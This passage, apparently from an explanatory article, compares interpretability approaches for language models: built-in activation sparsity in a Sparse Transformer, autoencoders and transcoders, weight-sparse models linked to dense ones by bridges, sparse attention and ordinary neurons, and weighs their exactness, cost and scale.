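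Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons because they had clear descriptions, and these make up only 9 per cent of the circuit. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Thirteen of the 23 are also listed with a minus sign, apparently because their negative activations are the relevant ones, which makes them more work to interpret.

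### What only sparse activations offer

We can't tell which approach is best by comparing circuit sizes, because each team counts differently. The Sparse Transformer's median of 12 neurons is for a single prompt, with attention running as usual. The 12 parts in OpenAI's quotation circuit cover a whole task and include attention, which is a harder standard to meet. Nobody in these studies trained an activation-sparse model and a weight-sparse one on the same text and tested both the same way.

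The approaches do differ clearly in other ways:

| Approach | What it makes readable | Match with the real computation | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | MLP neurons | Exact for MLP layers, leaves out attention | A new model with much wider MLP layers | Five layers, children's stories |
| Autoencoders and transcoders | Learned latents | Approximate, and impossible to check in ordinary models | Extra training for each model | Models in commercial use |
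| Sparse weights | Neurons, connections and attention | Exact parts, but circuits fail the strictest tests | A new model and 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | Exact for a slightly altered model | Further training and a small rise in loss | 7 billion parameters |
| Ordinary neurons | The location of one behaviour | Exact parts, which may have other meanings | No training | 9 billion parameters |

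The entry for commercial models refers to work that Gao and colleagues cite, in which other researchers traced circuits with transcoders but could not fully explain the attention patterns. Looser forms of activation sparsity have also been used in models with many more than five layers, including a SoLU model with 50 billion parameters.

Only strict, built-in activation sparsity gives the reader a short and exact account of an MLP layer on any input. In the Sparse Transformer, eight value vectors add up to the layer's whole output for any token. An autoencoder's list is equally short, but its sum always leaves out part of the output. In OpenAI's models, each neuron has few connections, but a quarter of the neurons can be active at once. With ordinary neurons, the reader gets a short list only after choosing a behaviour. The exactness of built-in sparsity also made the recovery test possible,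 so a sparse model can be useful even to people who study only dense ones.

The main obstacle to built-in sparsity is that the model has to be trained with it. An ordinary model spreads each layer's computation over many neurons, so keeping only eight per layer would discard most of it. Similarly, Draye and colleagues say that a hard TopK limit on attention breaks a model trained without one. Continued training can help, but the codebooks that Tamkin and colleagues added to a trained model still reduced its performance considerably.

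Training from scratch avoids this but produces a different model. Studying a sparse model won't necessarily explain why a deployed model gave a certain answer, even if both have the same loss, because the two may reach their predictions in different ways. Companies would therefore have to deploy the sparse model itself, which means wider layers and more computation in every new model they train.

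Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark instead of a double one. A second edit, meant to make the dense model output a colon, had a weaker effect. These are two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model, so the method is far from explaining a large model.

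The gradual approach that worked for attention might also work for MLP neurons. Researchers could take an existing model, penalise active neurons only while the loss stays below a target, and compare AutoInterp scores before and after. Draye and colleagues suggest extending sparsity to other parts of the transformer, but they tested only attention. The sparse model would start from the model people already use, but further training could still change how it computes its answers.
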